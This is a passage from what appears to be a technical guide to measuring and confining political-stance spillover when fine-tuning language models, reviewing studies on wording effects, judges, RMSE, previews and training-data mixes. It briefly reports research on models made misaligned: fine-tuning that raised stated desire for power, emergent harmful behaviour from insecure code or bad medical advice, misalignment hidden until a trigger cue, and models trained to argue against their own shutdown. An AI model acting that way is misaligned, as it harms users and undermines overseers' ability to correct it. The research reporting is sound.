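Some phrasings should reverse the question, because models tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Alali and colleagues asked whether Russia was justified in starting its 2022 military campaign against Ukraine, then whether it was unjustified. Answering yes to both shows only that the model tends to agree. They also paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with the same question about the Israelis, but this is not a true reversal, because someone could consistently answer yes to both.

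Since a model picks its words partly at random, each phrasing also needs several answers. Graham and colleagues used five in their rerun and averaged them into one score per question. To get a confidence interval for a category, they took the difference between the two models' scores on each question and drew 10,000 random samples of those differences, with replacement, each as large as the original set. The interval is the middle 95% of the sample means. Resampling questions rather than single answers matters because five answers to one question give little evidence of how the model would answer a different question.

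After right-leaning economics training, the shift on criminal justice was −0.32, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. That interval is narrow enough to show that spillover happened, but it would be too wide to show that a protected issue had not shifted. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the interval from ±0.10 to ±0.025 would take about sixteen times as many questions.

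Failing to detect a shift does not show that there was none. The model that Graham and colleagues trained on praise of classical music shifted by −0.04 on criminal justice, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.07. That interval includes zero, but also a shift half as large as the one from economics training. A stricter rule is to choose a tolerance before training, say ±0.05, and to pass a protected issue only if its whole interval lies within that tolerance. With forty protected issues, about two of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance even if nothing changed, so a single interval that excludes zero calls for a second test with fresh questions.

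### How far wording alone moves a stance

The wording of a test question can affect a model's answer, and that effect can be mistaken for the model's stance. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much politically loaded terms change the answers of ten models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions with the same policy content but different vocabulary. One version asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other referred to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The models moved toward the side whose vocabulary the question used, which the researchers call *ideological mimicry*.

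Changing the vocabulary switched the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Both figures are averages across two formats that gave quite different results.

| Models | Multiple choice | Open text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

GPT-6 Luna accounts for most of the closed models' reversals in multiple choice. It reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is stable just because it is commercial.

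On average across all ten models, the two vocabularies produced stances 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale, or about 18% of the scale's length. This is similar to the spillover from 200 economics answers in Graham and colleagues' experiment, which was about 20% of the scale. The models and questions differ, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues chose their terms to be loaded, but the comparison shows that a careless change of wording between two tests could easily look like spillover or hide it.

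Both models should therefore get the same questions. The main score should come from neutrally worded questions, and a few pairs with loaded wording can show whether the new stance holds when the wording changes. If a model trained to support a carbon tax supports "a fee on polluters" but opposes "a tax on energy", the training may have taught it to respond to a phrase. National election surveys are a good source of neutral wording, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used them for their baseline.

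The test prompts should also leave out information about the user, unless the developer wants to study its effect. Telling a model that the user was liberal instead of conservative moved its answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Such prompts also cause refusals. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of them, and it failed to answer more often when the user was described as conservative than as liberal. Averaging only the usable answers would bias the score, so the developer should report the refusal rate with the stance score for every issue.

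### Open answers, forced choices and survey items

Most people who use a language model ask it to write something rather than answer a questionnaire, so *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with writing requests. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing templates, such as a request for a blog post or a poem, from 1.77 million prompts in real conversations, and kept the original misspellings. Combining every template with every issue in neutral, positive and negative framings gives 2.49 million prompts. A classifier then labels each answer on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal.

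With neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 69 of those the position was neutral or ambivalent. A model can therefore regularly give balanced answers on a protected issue before training. If it stopped doing so after training, that would be spillover, even if its average lean stayed near the middle.

A developer can put new issues into the same templates. Fifty templates for each of forty issues, with five answers per prompt from each of the original and trained models, would produce 20,000 answers to label. The issues should be policies, such as "a carbon tax", because IssueBench scores whether a text presents its subject as good or bad, and a model could present immigration as good while favoring a lower limit on it.

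Open answers need a judge, which adds errors. The best classifier that Röttger and colleagues found, Llama-3.1 70B, had a macro F1 (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 on 500 hand-labeled answers. It scored 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same label, and it almost never confused support with opposition. A judge like this can therefore reliably detect a reversal, but it is weaker at detecting a move from "mostly pro" to "only pro". A partly confined change may cause such small moves on protected issues.

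Using several judges helps show which results depend on the judge. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took the median score from three judge models, which weren't shown which model had written the answer or which vocabulary the question had used. Any two judges agreed on the side (for, against or neutral) of 70% to 78% of open-weight models' answers, but only 40% to 58% of closed models' answers. The average effect of wording hardly depended on the judge, but the reversal rate in open text ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across judges, so averages are safer to report than counts of flipped issues. In a check on 200 answers, human raters put 80.5% on the same side as the median judge. Alali and colleagues found 58 of 60 labels correct in their own check, but the sample is so small that the true accuracy could be below 90%.

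A forced choice between two options needs no judge, because a program can read the letter. But the model can't give a balanced answer, so a slight preference can look like a firm stance. Scores can also reach the end of the scale. The GPT-4.1 model with left-leaning economics training picked the left-coded option on every criminal justice question, so the test could not measure a further move left. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, the open-weight models' multiple-choice and open-text scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases.

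Scoring survey items, such as those in OpinionsQA, from the model's answer probabilities requires no judge and avoids the randomness of sampling. Graham and colleagues recorded the probability that the model's first token would be each option letter, then measured how far probability would have to move along the ordered options to match each party's answers. This method needs access to the probabilities, which not every company provides, and it doesn't measure what the model would write after the first token.

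Subtracting closeness to Republicans from closeness to Democrats also loses information. Right-leaning economics training raised GPT-4.1's closeness to Republicans from 0.662 to 0.703 and left its closeness to Democrats almost unchanged, at 0.710. Left-leaning training reduced the model's closeness to both groups, but reduced its closeness to Republicans more. The difference score therefore moved toward Democrats, even though the model's answers had become slightly less like theirs.

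These methods can even give different rankings of which training data causes more spillover. The table compares the academic and chatbot-toned versions of the economics data. Its results columns show, in order, the mean shift over ten unrelated categories, the share of left-coded picks, and the OpinionsQA difference, which was +0.047 for the original model.

| Training data | Judged open answers | Forced choice | OpinionsQA |
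|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, academic | −0.20 | 23% | +0.008 |
| Right-leaning, chatbot tone | −0.13 | 27% | −0.002 |
| Left-leaning, academic | +0.19 | 84% | +0.072 |
| Left-leaning, chatbot tone | +0.16 | 83% | +0.073 |

By the judge's scores, the chatbot tone cut the rightward spillover by more than a third. The difference was small in forced choice, and on OpinionsQA the chatbot-toned model moved slightly further right than the academic one. The chatbot tone may mostly make a model's prose sound less partisan, while its choices change about as much as they do with the academic tone. This weakens the case for rewriting training answers in a neutral voice. It also supports using open answers as the main measure, since they are closest to what users see, and adding at least one measure that doesn't rely on a judge.

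### Mean shift and root-mean-square change

The simplest summary is the mean shift in each category. For category k, it is

Δₖ = mean over the questions q in k of [ s̄(q, trained) − s̄(q, original) ]

where s̄ is again the mean score over repeated answers. Opposite moves within a category cancel, so protected issues should have categories of their own, as narrow as the number of questions allows.

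A test with forty protected issues produces forty such numbers, and a developer comparing training methods will want one. Zhang and colleagues used the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. For a model trained on topic j out of n topics, with a stance score S from −1 (left) to 1 (right) on each topic,

RMSE = √[ (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (Sᵢ(trained) − Sᵢ(original))² ], summed over all topics i except j

Suppose a developer trains a model on one of six topics, and its views on the other five shift by 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares of these shifts are 0.16, 0.25, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.90. Dividing by five gives 0.18, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is about 0.42. The RMSE is slightly higher than the mean shift of 0.40 because squaring gives large shifts more weight.

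Very different results can produce the same RMSE of 0.42. Since squaring removes the sign, the figure would not change if two of the five topics had moved left instead of right. It would also be about 0.42 if four topics had stayed still and one had moved by 0.95. If that topic were abortion, the result would be much worse than a moderate drift everywhere for someone who wants an assistant with no new view on abortion. RMSE also treats linked and protected issues alike. If the 0.6 came from a linked issue that was supposed to move, a method that suppressed this change would get a better score. The formula also leaves out the target topic, so a model that learned nothing would get the best possible score, zero.

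RMSE also counts noise as change. Two runs of the same model never give identical scores, and squaring stops the random differences from canceling. A developer can estimate this floor by testing the original model twice and computing the RMSE between the two runs. Roughly,

(measured RMSE)² = (true RMSE)² + (noise RMSE)²

If two runs of the original model differ by 0.15 and the trained model differs from the original by 0.25, the true change is about 0.20. Noise was probably a problem in Zhang and colleagues' setup, because their judge had to label each answer left or right, with no neutral option. A balanced answer would be scored −1 or +1 largely by chance.

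It is better to compute RMSE over protected issues only and to report it with the mean shift, the largest single shift and the target shift. A separate table can compare each linked issue's shift with the shift permitted for it.

### Comparing methods at the same target shift

A method that changes the model's view on the target issue less will usually change its other views less too. In this invented example, a developer compares ordinary fine-tuning with a new method meant to confine the change to the target issue.

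| Run | Target shift | RMSE on protected issues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stopped after 100 steps | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, stopped after 200 steps | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary, finished after 400 steps | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| New method, finished | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The new method moved the target by only 0.6, with a spillover RMSE of 0.25. Ordinary training had an RMSE of only 0.20 when it reached the same target shift, so a developer satisfied with a shift of 0.6 would do better to stop ordinary training early. Comparing only the finished runs would suggest that the new method cuts spillover by 40%, because ordinary training ended with an RMSE of 0.42.

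Dividing spillover by target shift doesn't solve the problem. Both finished runs have a ratio of about 0.42, which would suggest that the methods are equally good. The ratio is misleading here because spillover grew faster than the target shift late in training. This can easily happen on a bounded scale, because the target score can't rise much once nearly every target answer supports the tax, but the protected scores can keep moving.

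In Graham and colleagues' runs on Gemma, spillover grew with the amount of training. Doubling the passes through the left-leaning economics data from four to eight raised the mean shift on other topics from +0.073 to +0.087. With right-leaning data, the same doubling moved the shift from −0.035 to −0.039.

Published comparisons often leave out the information needed to correct for this. Zhang and colleagues list RMSE for each training method in their tables but show the target shift only in separate charts. Graham and colleagues report scores on held-out economics questions for the academic training sets but not for the chatbot-toned ones. The chatbot-toned data spilled less by the judge's scores, but that may be because the model learned less economics from it.

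To compare methods fairly, a developer can save each model at regular intervals during training, measure target shift and spillover at every saved point, and plot spillover against target shift for each method. The developer then compares spillover where the curves reach the target shift chosen in advance. Low spillover doesn't count in favor of a method that never reaches that shift. Running each method several times with different random seeds shows whether the gap between the curves is larger than the variation between runs.

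### Previewing spillover with five examples

All of this testing happens after a developer has paid for training. A cheaper first step is to put some of the planned training examples into a prompt and see which answers change. Graham and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, placing five randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs from the economics data in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They presented the pairs as the model's own earlier answers and instructed it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, "not just economics". They then ran the usual test questions and repeated the procedure with five different draws.

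| Category | Right-leaning, preview | Right-leaning, fine-tuned | Left-leaning, preview | Left-leaning, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (held out) | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Criminal justice | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment and nature | −0.08 | −0.32 | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| Health and medicine | 0.00 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| Education philosophy | −0.06 | −0.19 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
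| Mean of all ten unrelated categories | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.21 |

On economics itself, the preview recovered most of the shift in both directions. It also forecast the left-leaning spillover fairly well, predicting the correct direction in every category and about 70% of the size. For right-leaning data, it missed nearly all of the spillover. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting indicates the direction of the effect, but this overstates the accuracy of the right-leaning preview. Six of the ten categories moved right, but only environment and education moved by more than 0.03, and criminal justice moved the wrong way. Criminal justice moved the wrong way again, by +0.11, when they repeated the test.

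The original model's political lean may explain the difference. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five left-leaning answers reinforce its existing tendency, while five right-leaning ones compete with its earlier training. Fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, changes what the model learned in that training. A preview that shows spillover is therefore a useful warning, but one that shows none is very weak evidence that fine-tuning will cause none, especially if the new stance goes against the model's usual lean.

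Graham and colleagues also tried the preview on two published experiments about other traits. One had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious and then measured twenty related attitudes, such as wanting more power. On average, the fine-tuned model expressed these attitudes 31.5% of the time, and a model prompted with ten training examples did so 27.4% of the time. Individual attitudes could differ more than these averages. The prompted model expressed a desire for more power 87% of the time, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned one. The other experiment had trained a model on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Putting examples of the code in a prompt did not have this effect. Graham and colleagues consider this expected, since a prompt can't undo safety training, but the preview would not have warned a developer about the harmful answers.

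Prompting a model with a description of the intended author is a poor substitute for giving it real examples. Telling GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasizes market efficiency moved its held-out economics answers by −0.35, further than fine-tuning did. On other topics, however, the prompt changed the tone of the answers more than their politics. In the consciousness experiment, telling the model to pretend to be conscious produced the related attitudes 82.3% of the time, far more often than training did.

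### Forecasting from the model's activations

A second kind of forecast uses the model's internals. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. The 66 values came from the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its models. None of the training concerned a stance on a political issue, so the results suggest a method for forecasting political spillover but don't test it.

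Liu and colleagues first needed a record of what training actually does. They used four open models and two ways of training: fine-tuning on sample answers, and direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable. They then gave every model 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be how strongly the original model's actions favored a value, from 0 to 1, and a′ the same score after training on another value. The effect of the training is

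G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, so G is 0.25. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25. Unlike a plain difference, G adjusts for the limited room near the ends of the scale. A developer could use the same formula for political scores between 0 and 1.

The forecasts used the models as they were before this training. For each value, each model wrote answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it. In one method, the researchers averaged the model's activations over each set of answers and used the difference between the two averages as the value's direction. If two values have similar directions, training on one should also strengthen the other. To check this, the researchers ranked all pairs of values by similarity and compared the ranking with the measured effects.

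The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real effects of training. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for methods of this kind at 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value may strengthen a second without the reverse being true. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means the forecast picks the more affected of two pairs of values about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

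Because written descriptions predicted spillover poorly, someone who sorts issues by reading them may miss that two unrelated-sounding issues move together. This seems to conflict with the workshop study that found weaker shifts at greater semantic distance, but that study compared political questions with a very different practical task. Similarity of meaning may distinguish politics from hobbies without helping much to rank political issues by likely spillover.

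To adapt the method, a developer with access to the model's activations would have the original model write answers for and against the carbon tax and each protected issue. The developer would then use the activations to compute a direction for each issue and rank the protected issues by their similarity to the carbon tax. The directions have to point the same way politically, or have their signs recorded, because a strong negative similarity also predicts movement. Someone fine-tuning a closed model might use an open one as a stand-in. In Liu and colleagues' study, similarity rankings from different models and training methods had an average correlation of 0.84, but the study tested general values and only two model families.

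At this accuracy, a forecast can help decide which issues most need extra test questions. If same-sex marriage ranks near the top of the forecast for a planned carbon tax dataset, it should be tested with more phrasings to get a narrower confidence interval. Issues near the bottom should stay in the test because the forecast will often be wrong about them.

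## Choosing the training data: neutral, balanced and opposing examples

A developer who wants a model to support a carbon tax has to train it on answers that support the tax, but can choose what else to include and how to write all the answers. Non-political answers might help the model keep its usual behavior on other subjects. Answers that lean the other way on other issues might stop it from inferring a general ideology. Researchers have tested how generic answers, balanced answers and changes of tone affect political stances. The closest evidence on opposing answers comes from training on bad medical advice, and most of the evidence on including reasons in the answers comes from training other habits, such as concern for animals.

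### Mixing in generic answers

If every training answer is political, the data doesn't distinguish a new view on economics from a new way of answering every question. Adding generic answers helps make that distinction. Graham and colleagues combined their 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks, then retrained GPT-4.1. They still trained it on each economics answer four times. The table shows the shifts on unrelated topics with and without the generic answers.

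| Category | Right-leaning alone | Right-leaning, mixed | Left-leaning alone | Left-leaning, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | +0.14 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
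| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Education philosophy | −0.21 | −0.03 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.07 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Mean | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.10 |

The left-leaning model kept about half of its off-target shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning model lost nearly all of its shift, with significant changes only on the environment and science.

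Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left. Right-leaning training works against that lean, so diluting it weakens its effect more. They also point to a test with prompts that invite hard-right views, scored from 0 (extreme) to 1 (safe). Mixing raised the right-leaning model's score from 0.60 to 0.78, close to the original model's 0.86, but barely changed the left-leaning model's score, from 0.88 to 0.89. This comparison adds little evidence, because the left-leaning model already scored as safe as the original without mixing, and Graham and colleagues did not repeat the test with hard-left prompts.

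A bigger problem is that they did not report how the mixed models answered held-out economics questions. Without those results, we can't tell whether the right-leaning model confined its new views to economics or just learned less from the economics examples.

Spillover may well fall simply because the model has learned less. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to give unsafe advice or flattery in one subject at a time, then counted how often the behavior appeared in other subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly raised or lowered the behavior in the trained subject and the other subjects together, so these choices reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. The study didn't cover political views or test generic answers, but its result is a good reason to distrust any drop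 in spillover reported without the size of the shift on the target issue.

Mixing may do more than weaken the training. If that were its only effect, every category's shift should shrink by roughly the same proportion, but the table shows that in the left-leaning model, the environment kept about 80% of its shift and cultural taste only 20%. Generic answers may protect subjects far from economics better than subjects close to it. If so, they would help least with issues such as fuel taxes or farm subsidies, which a developer working on a carbon tax would worry about most.

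Adding much more generic data may not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers on gender with either 10,000 or 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and trained Llama-2-7B on the result. Even when only about one example in fifty was partisan, the model's positions on the economy, immigration and race shifted substantially. Training on Alpaca alone also moved the model to the left, so the generic data was not politically neutral. Mixing may also only hide a behavior until some cue in the prompt triggers it, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found with bad security advice.

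### Why balanced answers can move a model

Balanced political answers may not be safer training data than generic ones, even though they show the model treating politics evenly. Graham and colleagues' balanced answer on the best tax base, for instance, weighs efficiency against fairness and the cost of administration. Training GPT-4.1 on 200 such answers moved it to the right in all ten unrelated categories, by 0.05 on average and by 0.11 on criminal justice.

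Much of this shift looks like a move to the middle. On held-out economics questions, GPT-4.1 started at 0.54, slightly left of center, and ended at 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. Balanced training moved Gemma-3 further right than right-leaning training did, and its scores show the same pattern more clearly. They started between 0.57 and 0.65 in the ten categories and ended between 0.51 and 0.55, and the three categories that started furthest left moved furthest. Gemma-3 had apparently learned to weigh both sides on every subject, and the judge scores such answers near 0.5.

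That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also moved right when it had to choose between two options, with no room to weigh anything. Its share of left-coded picks fell from 39% to 32%, further from an even split. The model with right-leaning training picked the left-coded option 21% of the time and the model with left-leaning training picked it 45% of the time, which puts the midpoint at 33%. By this test the balanced answers fall between the two partisan sets, but the midpoint is to the right of where Gemma started. Perhaps academic economics pushes Gemma's choices rightward whatever the conclusion.

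After balanced training, GPT-4.1's answers on OpinionsQA were closer to those of both Democrats (0.724, up from 0.709) and Republicans (0.690, up from 0.662).

Training on balanced data also made the model's answers to the hard-right prompts more extreme. On the first run, this time scored so that higher means more extreme, the balanced model scored 0.28, the same as the right-leaning model, compared with 0.09 for the original. In the later rerun it did somewhat better than the right-leaning model but still worse than the original. The balanced model gave no extreme answers, however, to open questions such as what it thinks about immigrants. A model that has learned to set out both sides of a tax debate may do the same when given a prompt about race and intelligence, where the original model would have rejected the premise.

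"Neutral" data can mean data whose answers sit in the middle of the political scale, or data that leaves the model's stances unchanged after training. If a model starts off-center, data that is neutral in the first sense will shift its stances. Only the second sense matters for confining a change to one issue. To establish that data is neutral in this sense, the developer has to train a copy of the original model on that data alone and run the whole test on the copy, because reading the answers isn't enough.

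Some balanced sets come close to leaving the model's other views unchanged. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the balanced answers in a chatbot's usual tone, the average shift on unrelated topics shrank to between −0.01 and −0.02. A set of 62 balanced answers to practical business questions barely moved the model. The obvious candidates for neutral data are answers that the original model wrote. Training on these is called replay, and it belongs with the methods that penalize departures from the original model.

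### Opposing answers on other issues

Answers that support a carbon tax suggest a left-leaning author. If the same training set also contains answers in favor of gun rights and school vouchers, a general left-wing ideology no longer explains the data. If training makes a model imitate the author it infers, the carbon tax answers should then change its other views less.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose that 45% of authors are left partisans, 45% are right partisans and 10% have mixed views. Partisans take their own side on 90% of issues, and mixed authors are equally likely to take either side. Given an author's positions on a few issues, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the author is to be of each kind, and then how likely they are to take the left-leaning side of a new issue. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation.

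| Positions in the training data | Left partisan | Right partisan | Mixed views | Left-leaning answer on a new issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left | 81% | 9% | 10% | 79% |
| One left, one right | 38% | 38% | 24% | 50% |
| One left, two right | 8% | 69% | 24% | 26% |
| Four left, four right | 7% | 7% | 87% | 50% |

The third row shows that opposing data can overshoot. The data takes right-leaning positions on two issues and a left-leaning position on one, so the most likely author is a right partisan, and the spillover reverses direction instead of disappearing.

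One issue on each side gives the desired 50% chance of a left-leaning answer, but that chance shifts easily. The author is still probably a partisan, though it's unclear of which side, so one more left-leaning clue, such as the wording of a user's question, raises the chance to 74%. With four issues on each side, the same clue raises it only to 54%. The variety of issues therefore matters as well as the balance, and the number of answers per issue may matter less.

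If spillover instead comes from a shared political direction in the model's activations, opposing answers should help because the left-leaning answers push the model one way along that direction and the right-leaning answers push it back. But equal numbers of each may not cancel out, so a developer would have to try several ratios. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved the model from near neutral to about −0.7 on immigration, while 100 right-leaning answers hardly moved it.

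A more basic problem with this design is that training a model to defend gun rights changes its view on a protected issue if the original model favored gun control. To avoid this, the developer can choose opposing issues on which the original model already holds the view needed, and train on its existing answers. For a left-coded target such as a carbon tax, those answers must lean right, and a left-leaning model may not have many. The developer could also let the model's views change on a few issues that the assistant will never discuss, but would have to count those issues as changed.

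A third option is to write target answers that argue for a carbon tax from several political starting points. A conservative economist might support the tax because the revenue could replace income tax, and an energy company might prefer a predictable tax to changing regulations. Including such arguments would weaken the model's inference that the author is left-wing, without adding examples about any protected issue. It could still change the model's views on linked issues, such as whether to cut income tax.

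No experiment appears to have tested opposing data on political stances. The closest test is in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, which describes attempts to make a model give bad medical advice without making it harmful elsewhere. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then mixed in good advice on other subjects, which should have contradicted the idea that a generally malicious person wrote the data.

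Diluting the bad medical advice with other data didn't work well. The harm still spread beyond medical questions when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. The researchers had to reduce that share to one part in twelve to stop the spread, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They suggest that giving bad advice everywhere is an easier rule to learn than giving it only when the question is medical. They eventually got the model to give bad advice only on medical questions by penalizing changes in its other answers instead of changing the mixture.

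Results may be better in politics, because many people hold mixed political views, whereas an adviser who is malicious only about medicine would be unusual. A model has presumably learned from text written by many people with mixed views. Graham and colleagues trained a model on praise of classical music, and it ended up right-leaning on relationships and left-leaning on the environment, so fine-tuning can produce a mixed set of positions.

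On the other hand, models tend to fall back on stereotypes. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied personas with unexpected opinions, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear power. They gave three open models the backgrounds of real survey respondents and asked them to predict the respondents' answers. On one set of political questions, all three models were right exactly 13.8% of the time, which suggests they were giving the same stock answers whatever the background. With extra training on each persona's dialogue, two models reached 47% to 48%, while the third's results varied widely between runs. The study tested how well models imitate a described person, not how stance training spreads, but its results suggest that an unusual combination of views takes more training to learn than a familiar one.

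Anyone who runs the missing experiment should keep the opposing answers the same length as the target answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behavior seemed to undo harmful training almost at once, but that much of this effect came from differences in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick recovery disappeared.

### Tone and format

Writing the economics answers in a chatbot's tone cut rightward spillover by about a third on average, based on the judge's scores, but the effect varied widely by topic. With right-leaning data, the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11, and the shift on non-Western politics shrank by half. The shifts on the environment and education stayed at about −0.24 and −0.22. With left-leaning data, the chatbot's tone made little difference on any topic.

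Tone had its clearest effect on unprompted extreme answers. Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions about their views on groups or topics such as immigrants or gay marriage. The model trained on academic right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 2% for the chatbot-toned version. The two did about equally badly on prompts that invite hard-right views, but the chatbot-toned version was much less extreme on a similar set inviting hard-left views (0.14 against 0.31, where higher is worse). The benefit didn't carry over to the classical music data, where the chatbot-toned model gave extreme answers to the open questions slightly more often (12%) than the original version (7%). Using a plain tone takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it won't by itself stop a change in one view from spreading to others.

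The style of training text can shift a model's politics even when the text has almost no political content. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an old essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It labeled nearly all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. But GPT-4.1 became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass after training on them. Replacing half of the data with the original excerpts reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it.

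GPT-4o-mini had not rewritten the original excerpts in this comparison, so part of the effect could come from having another model rewrite the text. A version in the style of a cookbook or a sports reporter would have settled that. Still, a developer who uses target answers written in the voice of a strong personality should expect the model to pick up more than the argument.

The format of the training examples may matter too. Terry trained each of the two sports-team models, both versions of Qwen2.5-32B, on just under a hundred exchanges in which a question about a favorite team was answered with only a team's name. Terry then asked nine political questions, each to be answered with a number from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while both trained versions spread their answers much more widely. They sometimes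 rated their support for gay marriage at 1, though the original almost always answered 9, and often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, though the original answered 5.

The coastal and Southern versions moved in similar ways, so regional politics doesn't explain the result. Terry suggests that the original model tends to deny having opinions, and a hundred blunt answers may have taught it to state them. Terry's other explanation is that the training may have damaged the model, making the extreme numbers partly noise. When asked to explain its ratings, the coastal version often produced nonsense, including a remark about taco ingredients when asked about abortion. Under either explanation, the format of the training examples, rather than their content, can change political answers. One-line opinions are therefore a poor format for stance training, and a developer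 who has to use them should also train a comparison model on one-line opinions about something harmless.

### Reasons in the training answers

A training answer that supports a carbon tax can give reasons specific to the tax, such as its cost compared with regulation, or appeal to a general principle, such as a duty to restrain markets. The general principle applies to many other issues, so training on it should change more of the model's other views. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly in political training, but experiments on other behaviors show that including reasons in the training data can make a model generalize more broadly.

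In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), a small model learned to put its final answers to math problems in a box. After training on examples alone, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to non-math questions. The figure rose to 94.5% when each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, which states the rule without limiting it to math.

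That is only part of the explanation, because a sentence unrelated to boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5%. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Adding any fixed sentence evidently causes some of the wider spread, so a stock phrase that opens every carbon tax answer might increase spillover even if it contains no political principle.

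They also trained models to show concern for animals or to argue against their own shutdown. Models showed more of the trained behavior in new situations when the training answers explained it with reasons specific to it, such as an animal's suffering, than when the answers gave ordinary practical reasons for the same advice. The model trained to care about animals still didn't bring them up when asked coding or factual questions. The reasons spread the behavior within the area where they applied, which is what a developer wants from target answers, provided that the reasons apply only to the target issue.

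The reasons a model learns for a view can also determine which of its other views change. Researchers at Anthropic trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by loyalty to American products. They then fine-tuned both on identical examples of those preferences. The first model came to favor affordability more generally, and the second came to favor America. If the same holds for policy, a model that learns to support a carbon tax because polluters should pay will probably also shift on congestion charges, while one that learns to support it as a cheap source of revenue may shift on other taxes.

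Giving issue-specific reasons is not enough to keep the change from spreading to other issues. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning answer on the tax base covers double taxation, profit-shifting and the cost of measuring income, with no slogans about liberty. Training on the data still shifted the model's answers on criminal justice. This may be because 200 such answers on many economic questions all reached right-leaning conclusions, and together they showed an ideology that no single answer stated. A dataset about one policy would show less of a pattern, which is a reason to keep the target narrow.

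A developer could also train the model to treat the stance as an assigned position. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained to favor American products under different justifications. A model that had learned the preference as an assigned rule cited that rule when asked why it had recommended IBM over Fujitsu, while a model that had learned to value American interests cited benefits to the country. A tenants' association could similarly train its model on answers that say "the association supports rent control" and explain the association's reasons. This might keep the stance from turning into a general political outlook, but models' explanations are only indirect evidence of how far their stances spread.

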